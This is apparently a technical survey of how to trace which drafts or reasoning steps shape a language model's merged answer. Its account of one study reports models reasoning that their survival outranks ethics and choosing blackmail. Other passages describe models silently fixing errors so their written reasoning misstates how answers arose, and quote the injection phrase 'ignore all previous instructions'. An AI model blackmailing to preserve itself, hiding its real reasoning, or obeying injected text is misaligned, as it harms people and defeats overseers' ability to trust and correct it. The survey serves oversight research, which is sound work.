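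The labels could mislead here as well. TROVE's definition makes the link to draft A a quotation, because the clause copies part of A's sentence word for word. A checker who treated quotations as safe would skip the clause that needs correcting. GenProve's annotation rules are stricter. They require the cited text to fully support the sentence, so an annotator following them should reject this link.

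### When a match is weak evidence

Even a perfect match may not show that the synthesizer used the draft, because in the runs without drafts, some answers matched drafts that the model never saw.

How much a match proves depends on how likely it would be without the draft. Suppose a synthesizer that used a draft's sentence would produce a close match 90% of the time. If the sentence is a textbook definition, a synthesizer that didn't use the draft might still match it 60% of the time. Starting from even odds, a match then raises the probability that the synthesizer used the draft only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If the sentence instead contains an invented sales figure that the synthesizer would otherwise produce 1% of the time, the probability rises to about 99%.

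The most useful matches are on details that a model is unlikely to produce twice independently, such as a false figure, a misspelled name or an odd phrase. Correct facts in ordinary wording are the least useful, even though they make up most of a good answer. Even a rare match can leave the source uncertain if several drafts contain the same figure, or if the synthesizer and the model that wrote the draft both got it from the same web page. If the merge can be rerun, changing the figure in the drafts tests whether the answer follows them.

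## Tracing drafts inside one model's reasoning

A reasoning model writes its drafts one after another in a single text, then acts as the synthesizer by continuing that text into an answer. It writes each part with all the earlier parts in its context, so later parts often still contain ideas from an earlier one after someone removes it.

Suppose a model reasons, "The ferry leaves at 9:40. The crossing takes 50 minutes. So it arrives at 10:30," and then answers 10:30. Deleting the first sentence and scoring the answer again would show almost no effect, because the last sentence still gives the arrival time. An upstream intervention would have the model rewrite everything from the first sentence on. If it writes 9:20, the answer becomes 10:10. But it may write 9:40 again, and then the rerun doesn't test whether the sentence mattered. A checker also can't shuffle the stretches of reasoning to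 test whether position matters, as it could with separate drafts, because each stretch may refer to the one before.

### Planting a false step

Xiong and colleagues added text instead of deleting it. They tested six open reasoning models on 198 hard science questions from the GPQA benchmark and 88 factual ones from MMLU, all multiple-choice. In the main results, the models continued reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-32B had written.

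A model has *intra-draft faithfulness* if the conclusion of its reasoning depends on the steps before it. To test this, Xiong and colleagues inserted a false restatement of the options at the start, middle or end of a model's reasoning. The restatement either shifted the labels, so that option A became B and so on, or introduced a mistake into the option the reasoning had originally chosen. They worded each version either as ordinary forward reasoning or as a second look at the question. The model then continued, and a language model judged whether the continuation openly corrected the false step or followed it. A model passed if it corrected the step and kept its conclusion, or followed the step and changed its conclusion to match.

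*Draft-to-answer faithfulness* means that the final answer comes from the reasoning. The researchers changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning by stating a different answer or by having GPT-4o-mini write an argument for one. They then measured *draft reliance* and *draft-answer consistency*. Draft reliance is how often the model gives the same answer whether it answers immediately or writes an explanation first. Draft-answer consistency is how often the final answer matches the altered conclusion. Each cell below gives the GPQA result followed by the MMLU result.

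| Model | Intra-draft faithfulness | Draft reliance | Draft-answer consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.5% / 57.2% | 48.7% / 80.3% | 39.7% / 78.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.1% / 49.2% | 68.2% / 78.4% | 43.5% / 57.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 55.0% / 64.8% | 71.2% / 93.1% | 46.4% / 64.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.8% / 68.0% | 67.1% / 94.5% | 40.8% / 81.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 58.1% / 65.6% | 83.8% / 85.6% | 19.5% / 13.4% |
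| Skywork-OR1-32B | 55.9% / 68.2% | 66.8% / 78.1% | 29.9% / 49.6% |

Larger models passed the planted-step test more often, but even the best failed about four times in ten on GPQA. The wording of the planted step greatly affected the pass rate. When the step shifted the GPQA labels, QwQ passed 40% of the time if the step was worded as forward reasoning and 69% if it was worded as a second look.

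Models often reasoned further in the answer stage. On GPQA, having them write an explanation first changed between 16% (QwQ) and 51% (the 7B model) of their answers. For one question about Tunisia, the altered reasoning ended by choosing option B, 39%. QwQ chose B when it had to answer immediately, but when it could explain first, it argued for 24% and chose A.

QwQ's low consistency is harder to interpret. The reasoning before the altered conclusion still supported the original answer, so a model that doesn't adopt the altered conclusion may be following the draft's reasoning more closely than one that does. It may also be solving the problem from scratch. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that departing from the draft's conclusion can improve accuracy. A control with no draft would help distinguish these explanations.

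### Scoring every sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) scored sentences that the model itself had written. They mainly used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten hard mathematics problems that it solved 25 to 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

Their main method is resampling:

1. Cut the reasoning just before a sentence and have the model continue to a final answer 100 times.
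2. Cut it just after the sentence and do the same.
3. From the first batch, keep only the continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning, judged by embeddings.
4. Compare the final answers in the two batches.

The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of answers have the same proportions. If p is each answer's share when the sentence is kept and q is its share when the sentence is replaced, the score is Σ q ln(q/p), summed over the answers. Suppose the model answers 19 in 90% of continuations when the sentence is kept and in 40% when it is replaced. In the rest, it answers 20. The score is then 0.4 ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75.

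In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated 20, from five digits of four bits each. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. The model's chance of reaching 19 fell until it wrote a sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal first, then rose sharply. Earlier studies had measured a step's importance by stopping the model and making it answer. That method missed this sentence's importance because the model had not yet done the conversion.

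Resampling handles absorbed content well, since the model rewrites everything after the cut, but a solution of average length needs about 14,400 continuations.

Bogdan and colleagues also looked for attention heads that repeatedly attend to a few earlier sentences, which they call receiver heads. For each head, they averaged the attention each sentence got from sentences at least four places later, then picked the heads where a few sentences stood out most. These heads seem to matter for reasoning. Switching off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads lowered its accuracy from 64% to 28% when those 512 were receiver heads, and to 37% when they were mostly other heads from the same layers.

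The remaining method blocks all attention from later text to one sentence and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change in each later sentence. The later text stays in place, so the method measures only direct links. In the binary problem, the method linked the model's decision to check its answer of 20 with the later sentences where the model got 19 and explained the difference.

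Resampling and receiver heads both gave more weight to sentences that make a plan or express doubt than to sentences that calculate or recall a fact. Their results differed for sentences that check earlier work, which got a lot of attention but had little effect on the answer. Agreement on individual sentences was weak, with an average rank correlation of about 0.2 between any two of the three methods, though resampling and blocking reached 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the methods measure partly different things. The correlation is still too weak for a checker to judge a particular sentence by attention alone.

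The pattern for planning and doubt held when they repeated the resampling and the receiver-head scoring on a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They call the work preliminary and give several caveats:

- Several earlier sentences may each be enough to produce a later one, and the scores don't fully account for this. They also didn't formally study how the model corrects errors.
- When few continuations begin with a different sentence, the resampling score is noisy.
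- Position affects attention scores in two opposing ways. A late sentence competes with more earlier ones for attention, but it is also closer to the sentences that follow it. They found no sign that this overturned their results, and corrected for it only by ignoring the nearest sentences.
- Blocking attention puts the model in a state it never encounters in normal use.

### When a removed idea comes back

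*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) deals with the redundancy problem by removing a sentence's content and resampling, then doing so again whenever the content reappears later in the reasoning. The number of attempts it takes before the content stops reappearing is the sentence's *resilience*. The paper then measures the sentence's effect using only runs in which the content never returned.

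They applied this to a scenario in which four models sometimes resort to blackmail. Some of the reasoning includes statements that look like motives, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." It took about one to four attempts to remove these statements, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had more effect. All types of sentence had looked about equally important under the ordinary resampling score.

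Planted text may also influence a model less than the model's own text. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, the rate of blackmail barely changed. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. So the tests by Xiong and colleagues could understate how much a model depends on its own steps.

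Influence can also be spread across many sentences, so that no single one stands out. Macar and colleagues told a model that a professor favoured a wrong answer, and collected 40 responses that gave this answer without mentioning the professor. They then gave the model the same questions without the hint, along with increasingly long portions of the reasoning from those responses. The wrong answer usually became more likely gradually. A checker looking for one bad sentence in such a response would probably not find it.

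Once trained, AT2, the method that learns which attention heads to count, takes far less computation than resampling. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used it to trace a model's final response to sentences and tokens in its reasoning and in any supplied passage. They tested it with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on reading-comprehension questions and on opinion questions about global issues. Much as it did for supplied passages, AT2 roughly matched ContextCite and beat averaged attention and gradients.

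However, AT2 is trained and tested by hiding parts of the text, mostly at random, and leaving the rest unchanged. The model never rewrites its reasoning without the hidden parts, so AT2's scores mainly reflect what the answer drew on directly. In the ferry example, AT2 would probably give more credit to the sentence with the arrival time than to the departure time it came from.

### Errors the model fixes without saying so

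In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) planted whole arguments instead of single steps. For each of 7,186 problems in seven areas, including code, mathematics and law, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers put this argument at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. Then o3 identified which answer each part of the output favoured: the new reasoning, any explanation and the final answer. Its judgments closely matched those of human annotators.

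A model counts as faithful on a problem if it meets three conditions:

- Its normal output, without the planted argument, sticks to one position or explains any change.
- Its output after the planted argument does the same.
- The planted argument changes the position of either its reasoning or its final answer.

They scored only cases where the planted argument disagreed with the model's normal reasoning. Across twelve open models, 50.3% of these cases were faithful. The rate was lowest for code (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%), and highest for law (70.2%). In two model families, adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered the faithfulness rate by 10 to 14 percentage points.

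The remaining 49.7% should not be read as the rate of hidden reasoning, because it can include cases where the model openly points out the planted flaw and returns to its original answer, as a reviewer would want. As the formula is written, these cases fail the third condition because neither the model's reasoning nor its answer has changed position.

*Silent correction* means the model fixes the planted error without saying so. Han and colleagues give no single rate for it, but they associate it with cases where only the final answer changed position. The table shows how common these were among cases where the planted argument had some effect.

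| Model | Faithful | Only the answer changed | Only the reasoning changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 73.3% | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| Llama-Nemotron-Super | 68.5% | 3.2% | 8.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64.2% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.4% | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| MiMo-RL-Zero | 58.7% | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.5% | 3.3% | 5.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 56.5% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
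| MiMo-RL | 46.3% | 2.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.0% | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 1.1% | 49.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 0.9% | 52.3% |
| Magistral-Small | 26.1% | 1.5% | 34.6% |

Mathematics had the highest answer-only share, at 9.4%. These figures probably miss many silent corrections. If the reasoning follows the planted error but the model still gives its original, correct answer, the case goes in the last column because the answer hasn't changed. Han and colleagues interpret that column as cases where the reasoning failed to change the answer, but the same response could also be a silent correction.

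Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, measured silent correction more directly. They planted an arithmetic mistake and compared the conclusion of the reasoning with the final answer. In one example, the planted line was 3 + 4 = 6. The reasoning carried the mistake through to a total of $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18.

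On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three distilled R1 models reached a right answer after wrong reasoning without openly correcting the mistake in 55 to 78% of cases. They openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. On the harder MATH-500 problems, they left the mistake uncorrected but still answered correctly in 41 to 59% of cases. Qwen3-4B openly corrected itself much more often, in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and 81.9% of MATH-500 cases. It reached a right answer without an open correction in 20.1% and 10.8% of cases, respectively.

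Phan and colleagues considered whether the models were ignoring the reasoning and solving the problem from scratch. Silent corrections still occurred when the researchers hid the question, and also when they made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". They conclude that the models detect the error internally. But the models could still be solving the problem from scratch with the question hidden, because the reasoning may restate it.

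Models rarely fixed their *own* mistakes this way. When no errors were planted, a right answer followed wrong reasoning on at most 1.9% of problems, partly because the reasoning was seldom wrong. Even when it was wrong, no model recovered more than about 11% of the time on either benchmark. One likely reason is that experimenters plant errors in problems the model can usually solve, whereas a model's own error is often a sign that it can't solve the problem. Rates from planted errors therefore don't show how often a model will correct its own mistakes in ordinary use.

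### What a reviewer can learn from written reasoning

A reviewer who finds a mistake in the reasoning can't assume that the mistake affected the answer. If the answer is right anyway, there may be no record of how the model got from the mistake to the right answer. The reasoning then can't justify the answer, and the reviewer has to check it independently. Searching the reasoning for phrases such as "wait" or "I made a mistake" will miss corrections that the model never wrote down.

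Written steps can still strongly affect the final answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) describes activation patching on Qwen3-4B with multi-step problems. Replacing the internal values stored for one written step changed the final answer to the predicted alternative in 78.3% of 851 tests, compared with 9 to 13% for random positions. Editing the step's text changed the answer even more often. But *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step almost never had a meaningful effect, because the model could recover the answer from other steps. The results may differ because some reasoning chains repeat themselves more than others.

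A step can also get a low score under resampling because the model can redo it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a logical expression that a strong model can evaluate correctly from any point in its reasoning. Every step would then score near zero, even if the final answer follows from those steps. As with separate drafts, a low score doesn't show that the model didn't use the step.

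A model's stated confidence is not much help in finding its errors. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 when their reasoning was wrong and 4.87 when it was right. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity distinguished wrong reasoning from right with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.59 for one using only the text. The researchers could not use the internal signal to correct the errors, but a reviewer with access to it could use it to decide which answers to check first.

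If the model is open, the reviewer can test a suspicious sentence by cutting the reasoning just before the error first appears and generating new continuations. The reviewer then sets aside those that repeat the error and compares the answers. This is usually impossible with a closed model because, as Han and colleagues note, closed services often prevent users from editing the reasoning. The researchers instead planted arguments in GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an earlier conversation turn. The faithful rates in mathematics were 13.3% and 86.7%, respectively, but GPT-5.1 often treated the planted argument as the user's and criticized it. The gap may therefore reflect whether each model treated the argument as its own or the user's, and the researchers left both models out of their main comparison.

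## What happens to a flawed draft when it is merged

A synthesizer can fix a mistake in a draft without saying so, as a reasoning model sometimes does with a mistake in its own reasoning. It can also repeat the mistake, or change it so much that a search for the draft's words won't find it.

### What can happen to an error

Suppose a company's revenue was 12 million. One draft has the correct figure, and another contains the sentence "Revenue may have reached 14 million, by one unaudited estimate." The synthesizer could treat the second draft's error in six ways, or it could introduce a new error.

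| What happens | Final answer | Mark left in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | "Revenue may have reached 14 million, by one unaudited estimate." | The draft's words and figure |
| Reworded | "An estimate that nobody has audited puts sales at 14 million." | The figure, but few of the words |
| Stripped of its qualification | "Revenue reached 14 million." | The figure; only the draft shows that a warning is missing |
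| Averaged with the right value | "Revenue was about 13 million." | A figure that lies between two drafts' figures and appears in neither |
| Corrected | "Revenue was 12 million." | None |
| Dropped | Nothing about revenue | A gap, which only someone who has read the drafts would notice |
| Added by the synthesizer | "Revenue was 21 million." | A figure that no draft contains or explains |

Models can copy an error from a text even when they answer correctly without it. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) planted false statements, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, in short texts and told small models to answer only from the text. On 279 items that two models had both answered correctly without the text, Pythia-2.8B repeated the falsehood 95% of the time. Mamba-2.8B, which was trained on the same data but does not use attention, repeated it 75% of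 the time. These models had no training in following instructions, so a current model told to check the drafts it merges may copy less.

Losing a draft's qualification is more dangerous than copying its error unchanged, because the error then looks more certain than it did in the draft. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested how well a restriction on an agent's work survives when another agent passes it on. When the next agent received the restriction directly, an auditing model found no loss in any of 120 cases. When the message put a plan or deadline before the restriction, the auditing model found some loss in 28.3% of cases. The researchers wrote these messages to weaken the restriction, so the figure doesn't show how often ordinary summaries weaken one.

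The qualification can also disappear before the merge. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent weighing several explanations that must pass on a single answer. The next agent then sees its tentative choice as a settled fact. A synthesizer could copy such a draft exactly, and comparing the draft with the final answer would not reveal the lost qualification.

### Following claims through a chain

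In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues measured how often several of these outcomes occur. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. The first agent answered a question, and each later agent read the question and all the earlier answers before writing its own. A program split every answer into single claims and scored them for factual error, using reference facts and a judging model. It then used embeddings to match each claim to the closest one in the next answer.

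| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% | 35.2% |
| False and unchanged | 24.7% | 17.9% | 21.3% |
| False but weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| False and made worse | 8.9% | 5.6% | 7.3% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| True, but distorted or needlessly removed | 3.4% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| Changed in meaning | 2.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

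Correction was the most common outcome, but 48% of the claims were still false to some degree after a rewrite. "Deleted" means only that the program found no similar claim in the next answer, so this category could include heavily reworded errors. The categories also don't separate averaging from other changes.

Over a three-agent chain, the average error score fell from 0.422 to 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The later agents seem to have removed some true details along with the false ones.

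Rewriting may not explain the whole improvement in the error score. GPT-5.3's average score is identical to the first position's average to six decimal places, and Llama-3-70B's is identical to the third position's. The main runs therefore seem to have always put GPT-5.3 first and Llama third, and Llama may make fewer unsupported claims. In a separate test of six orders, GPT-5.3's answers scored 0.326 or 0.338 when it went last, compared with 0.418 when it went first. So reading earlier answers probably does reduce errors, but by less than the main result suggests.

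### One misleading agent

An error may be harder to remove when a draft argues for it. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tested this in a mixture-of-agents system using models from 2024. Three agents wrote drafts, three more read those drafts and wrote new ones, and a synthesizer read only the second set.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-3.1-70B had a win rate of 38.1% by itself and 49.2% as the synthesizer. Wolf and colleagues then told one of the seven agents, in the second layer, to argue for the opposite conclusion and allowed it to invent evidence. The win rate fell to 37.9%, which cancelled the benefit of merging. That agent was Llama-3.1-405B, and switching it from truthful to misleading lowered the win rate by 11.3 points. The same switch lowered it by 7.0 points when the agent was an 8-billion-parameter model and by 4.5 points when it was Mixtral-8x22B.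 Larger synthesizers were no more resistant on this benchmark.

They did resist better on a second task, a set of 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. The synthesizer couldn't see the passage, so it had to rely on the drafts. Truthful agents received the right answer and argued for it. A *promoter* received a wrong answer instead and argued for that, much as an honestly mistaken agent would. An *opposer* also argued against the right answer and could make things up. The table gives the synthesizer's accuracy when every other agent had the full passage.

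| Synthesizer | All truthful | One promoter | One opposer | Three opposers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 92.4% | 71.8% | 23.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.4% | 96.4% | 87.8% | 39.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 99.0% | 97.6% | 91.8% | 43.0% |

One mistaken draft barely lowered the two larger models' scores when the other agents were right. But with three opposing agents, even the largest model did slightly worse than the 45.9% it scored with no drafts.

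The last column shows the most serious problem for tracing. Two of those three opposers were in the first layer, so the synthesizer never received their drafts. It received one misleading draft in each of the last two columns, yet the 70B model's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 39.2% between them. The extra errors must have come through the second-layer drafts of truthful agents, even though those agents had the passage and the right answer. A checker who removed drafts only from the synthesizer's prompt might blame a truthful agent for an error that began one layer earlier.

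The harm done by misleading agents also depended on their layer. With the 70B synthesizer, three misleading agents in the first layer reduced accuracy to 23.2%, while three in the second layer reduced it to 64.2%. Those in the second layer had read truthful drafts, which seems to have made their own drafts less misleading. When Wolf and colleagues hid the earlier drafts from the misleading agents, the agents instead did more harm the closer they were to the synthesizer.

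The worst case came when each agent had a different part of the passage. Mixtral-8x22B scored 37.9% without drafts and 92.8% with truthful ones. One opposer in the second layer, which ignored the earlier drafts, cut accuracy to 44.3%. Removing the opposer's draft before the merge raised accuracy by 45.1 points, even though this also removed its part of the passage. So nearly all the damage came from the false argument rather than the missing information.

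Wolf and colleagues also tried using embeddings to sort the second-layer drafts into two groups, then discarding the smaller group. This restored accuracy to 82%. It worked because most of the drafts were right, but the same filter would discard a correct draft that disagreed with two wrong ones.

Newer models may do better, as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did when given wrong draft solutions to mathematics problems, but they could solve most of those problems themselves. A synthesizer that can't see the passage has only the drafts to work from, and lead agents that merge research reports are often in a similar position.

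### Whether one error causes the next

A high rate of consecutive errors doesn't prove that each error caused the next. In *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis*, Paul, Murphy and colleagues (2026) introduced DeepSynth, a set of tasks that require combining official data from several websites. They scored each step of 40 tasks for three models and counted a score below 50 out of 100 as a failure. After a failed step, the next step failed 91 to 100% of the time. They conclude that early failures to find data cascade through the later steps.

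The conclusion is plausible, since a model can't analyse figures it never found, but the rate is weak evidence for it. Average scores were between 2.6 and 12.4 on the first two steps and lower after that. If 95% of all steps fail, a failed step will be followed by another about 95% of the time even when neither affects the other. A fair test would compare the failure rate after failed steps with the rate after successful ones, and there can't have been many successful ones. The models also scored 16.7 to 20.1 on their final answers, higher than on any step, so they may have reached some answers without getting the steps meant to lead to them right.

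Sadi and colleagues ran a better-controlled test within single answers. They collected 111 answers in which one of three models stated a wrong fact and then built further claims on it. They cut each answer at the wrong fact, inserted the right one and had the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

Sadi and colleagues also inserted a different wrong fact as a control. Among the 97 answers where the model continued in both versions, 54.6% had no later error after the right fact and 60.8% had none after the wrong one, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.38). Changing the fact helped, but there was no sign that making it true helped further, so the improvement doesn't prove that the first error caused many of the others or that correcting it fixed them.

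When asked the question separately, the models answered correctly in only 2 of 111 cases. Replacing the fact may have stopped the model from inventing further details based on it. Alternatively, the model may have invented the later details independently of that fact and happened to invent fewer the second time.

The same thing could happen in a merged answer. If a synthesizer copies an invented founding date and then adds a few sentences about the company's early years, those sentences may also be false, even though no draft contained them. Correcting the date and regenerating the rest would not make the rest reliable, since about half of the continuations in this experiment still contained an error even after the fact was corrected.

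### Errors that appear in no draft

Synthesizers also make mistakes when their input is correct. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (Rao, Swarnakar and Syed, 2026) studies an agent that answers questions about a database of 8.6 million Chicago crime records. The model gpt-oss-120b writes a database query, a program runs it, and the model then restates the result in plain English. Here, the query result serves as the draft.

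For some questions, the query returned a single whole number of at least 1,000. Of 849 answers to these questions, only 399 (47%) repeated the number exactly. In one case, the query returned 2,158,897 arrests and the answer gave 2,158,806. Readers would have no reason to doubt such a number, since it is about the right size and looks precise.

The 47% is an average of two different periods. The model copied the number correctly in about 20% of the first 560 answers and in all of the remaining 289. The change came partway through a series of identical runs, and Rao and colleagues had not changed their code. They suggest that the hosting company may have changed how it ran the model, but they couldn't confirm this. A developer who tested the system only in the later period would have found no copying errors.

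When an answer gets a number from a query result wrong, most tracing methods would still lead a checker to that result. Removing the result would make the number disappear from the answer, and an embedding search would match the sentence to the result. Rao and colleagues propose the simplest safeguard, a program that checks whether every number in the answer appears in the result. With drafts, this check would also flag legitimate totals and percentages that the synthesizer calculated, and would miss a correct number attached to the wrong year.

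Reasoning errors are harder to catch than miscopied digits. Paul and colleagues examined 32 failed DeepSynth tasks by hand, all from one system that used GPT-4.1. In 16 of them, the system found the right information but drew a wrong conclusion from it. *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* (2026) describes a subtler problem, in which every fact behind an answer was true but none showed that the list was complete. Checking each fact separately would not reveal this problem.

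### Why agreement between drafts is weak reassurance

If three drafts each have a 10% chance of getting a figure wrong and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only 0.1% of the time. If they all copied the figure from one web page that has a 10% chance of being wrong, they will all be wrong 10% of the time. When the drafts agree, the agreement looks the same in both cases, so the checker has to look at where each draft got the figure.

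Drafts by the same model can share errors even without a common source. In Farmanfarmaian's experiments, many wrong answers written without drafts matched wrong answers in the drafts. Different models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions with three wrong options. When both models were wrong, they would pick the same option a third of the time by chance, but one pair of related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models.

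*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this problem. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two models accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

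p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept a false claim is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, or 1% if their errors are independent. In one set of tests on open models, the correlation averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, which would give 4.2% and 3.3%. Choosing a model from another family therefore helps less than choosing one that makes fewer errors. In the actual tests, the benefit of using different families was small and inconsistent. Under one way of reading the models' judgments, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across them. Under another, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

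These models judged claims someone else had written, so the rates may differ for drafts. Gorbett and colleagues also offer a partial check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they share an error. But the check misses the error if both models consistently get the comparison backwards.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) explains that agreement among models is still a good sign of a correct answer when wrong answers scatter, because then only the right answer attracts many votes. Agreement fails as a sign when a question has one tempting wrong answer, and if every model chooses that answer, no measure of agreement can reveal the mistake. How often all models fail together depends on the subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all the models failed on 5.2% of MATH-500 problems,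 about 2.5 times as often as pairwise correlations suggested, but on none of 130 graduate-level science questions.

Even a simple counting rule can give an answer extra weight because it was repeated. The system in *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* combined answers by adding up the scores of every submission. On one question, the right answer scored 100. The wrong answer went through the evidence check twice, failing once with 77.1 and passing once with 100. It won with a total of 177.1, partly because the system counted an attempt it had rejected.

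### Two half-right drafts and one false statement

Suppose a factory made 50,000 batteries in 2024 and 500 of them failed inspection, a failure rate of 1%. Two drafts each get one of these numbers right:

- Draft A: "In 2024, 500 of the factory's 40,000 batteries failed inspection."
- Draft B: "In 2024, 800 of the factory's 50,000 batteries failed inspection."

The synthesizer takes the wrong number from each draft, divides 800 by 40,000, and writes, "In 2024, 2% of the factory's batteries failed inspection." Neither draft contains this claim. Draft A implies a rate of 1.25% and draft B implies 1.6%.

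For the ablation scores, suppose the synthesizer writes 2% with probability 0.60 when it has both drafts and 0.01 when it has only one or neither. These are the results a checker could expect from each kind of trace:

| Trace | Result |
|---|---|
| Log | The synthesizer read both drafts |
| Control without drafts | The model almost never gives 2%, so the drafts mattered |
| Leave-one-out | 0.59 for each draft |
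| Shapley value | About 0.30 for each draft |
| Attention | Perhaps high weights on 800 and 40,000, but perhaps also on the two numbers the synthesizer rejected |
| Citation | Draft A, draft B or both, though neither gives a rate of 2% |
| Text matching | Similar wording in both drafts, but no match for 2% |
| Support check | Neither draft supports the claim by itself |
| Substitution | The answer changes with B's 800 and A's 40,000, but not with the other two numbers |

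The ablation scores correctly show that both drafts were necessary, but they could be exactly the same if the synthesizer had combined the two right numbers and written 1%. The support check would also reject 1%, because neither draft supports it. A more lenient check that pooled the numbers from both drafts could accept both 2% (800 of 40,000) and 1% (500 of 50,000).

Substitution is the most informative test here. Changing B's 800 to 1,200 would raise the answer to 3%, and changing A's 40,000 to 20,000 would raise it to 4%. The checker would then know which two numbers produced the 2% and could compare them with the factory's inspection and production records.

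## Using a trace to oversee a merged answer

In the battery example, a reviewer could find the two numbers behind the false 2%, but only after deciding the 2% was worth investigating. How much a trace helps depends on whether the reviewer wants to check that a claim is true, find planted text, find the step where a run went wrong, or decide who was responsible.

### Checking a claim

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether traced sources help a model judge its own answers. Llama-3-8B used supplied text to answer 1,000 questions from each of the HotpotQA and Natural Questions datasets. ContextCite, which scores sources by deleting them in random combinations, identified the sources that had most affected each answer. The researchers then showed the same model only those sources and asked whether it could conclude that the answer was correct. The probability it gave to "yes" separated right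 answers from wrong ones substantially better than it did when the model saw the whole context.

Some of this gain may come from giving the model less to read. In a related test, the model's answers also improved when it answered again from only the highest-ranked sources. The checking test used the full context as its comparison, so it doesn't show whether sources chosen for their influence work better than sources an ordinary search would find.

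A bigger limitation for merged drafts is that the check can catch a mistake the synthesizer made, such as dropping a qualification, but not one it copied from a draft. The supplied text in these datasets came from Wikipedia and is mostly accurate, so an answer that follows from it is probably true. Drafts are less reliable, and an answer that repeats a draft's invented sales figure would still pass.

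A reviewer can catch an inherited mistake only by checking it against an outside source, and a trace can make that source quicker to find. If the sales figure came from the second draft, and that draft cites page 14 of an annual report, the reviewer can check the figure on that page.

### Finding planted text

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in text that a model will read, such as a web page. A sub-agent could copy the instruction into its report, and the synthesizer might then follow it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on handwritten instructions like "ignore all previous instructions" and on strings that a program had optimized to control the model. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

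Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, tried a harder version. They inserted five copies of an instruction at random places in documents that averaged between about 10,000 and 18,000 words. The instruction told the model to give a particular wrong answer. Their program looks for the responsible passages by testing groups:

1. Divide the context into passages, and choose K, the number of passages to report.
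2. Split the passages into halves, then quarters and so on, until there are more than K groups.
3. Score each group by its effect on the probability of the answer, for example with Shapley values.
4. Keep the K highest-scoring groups and discard the rest.
5. Split each remaining group in half, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until every group is a single passage.

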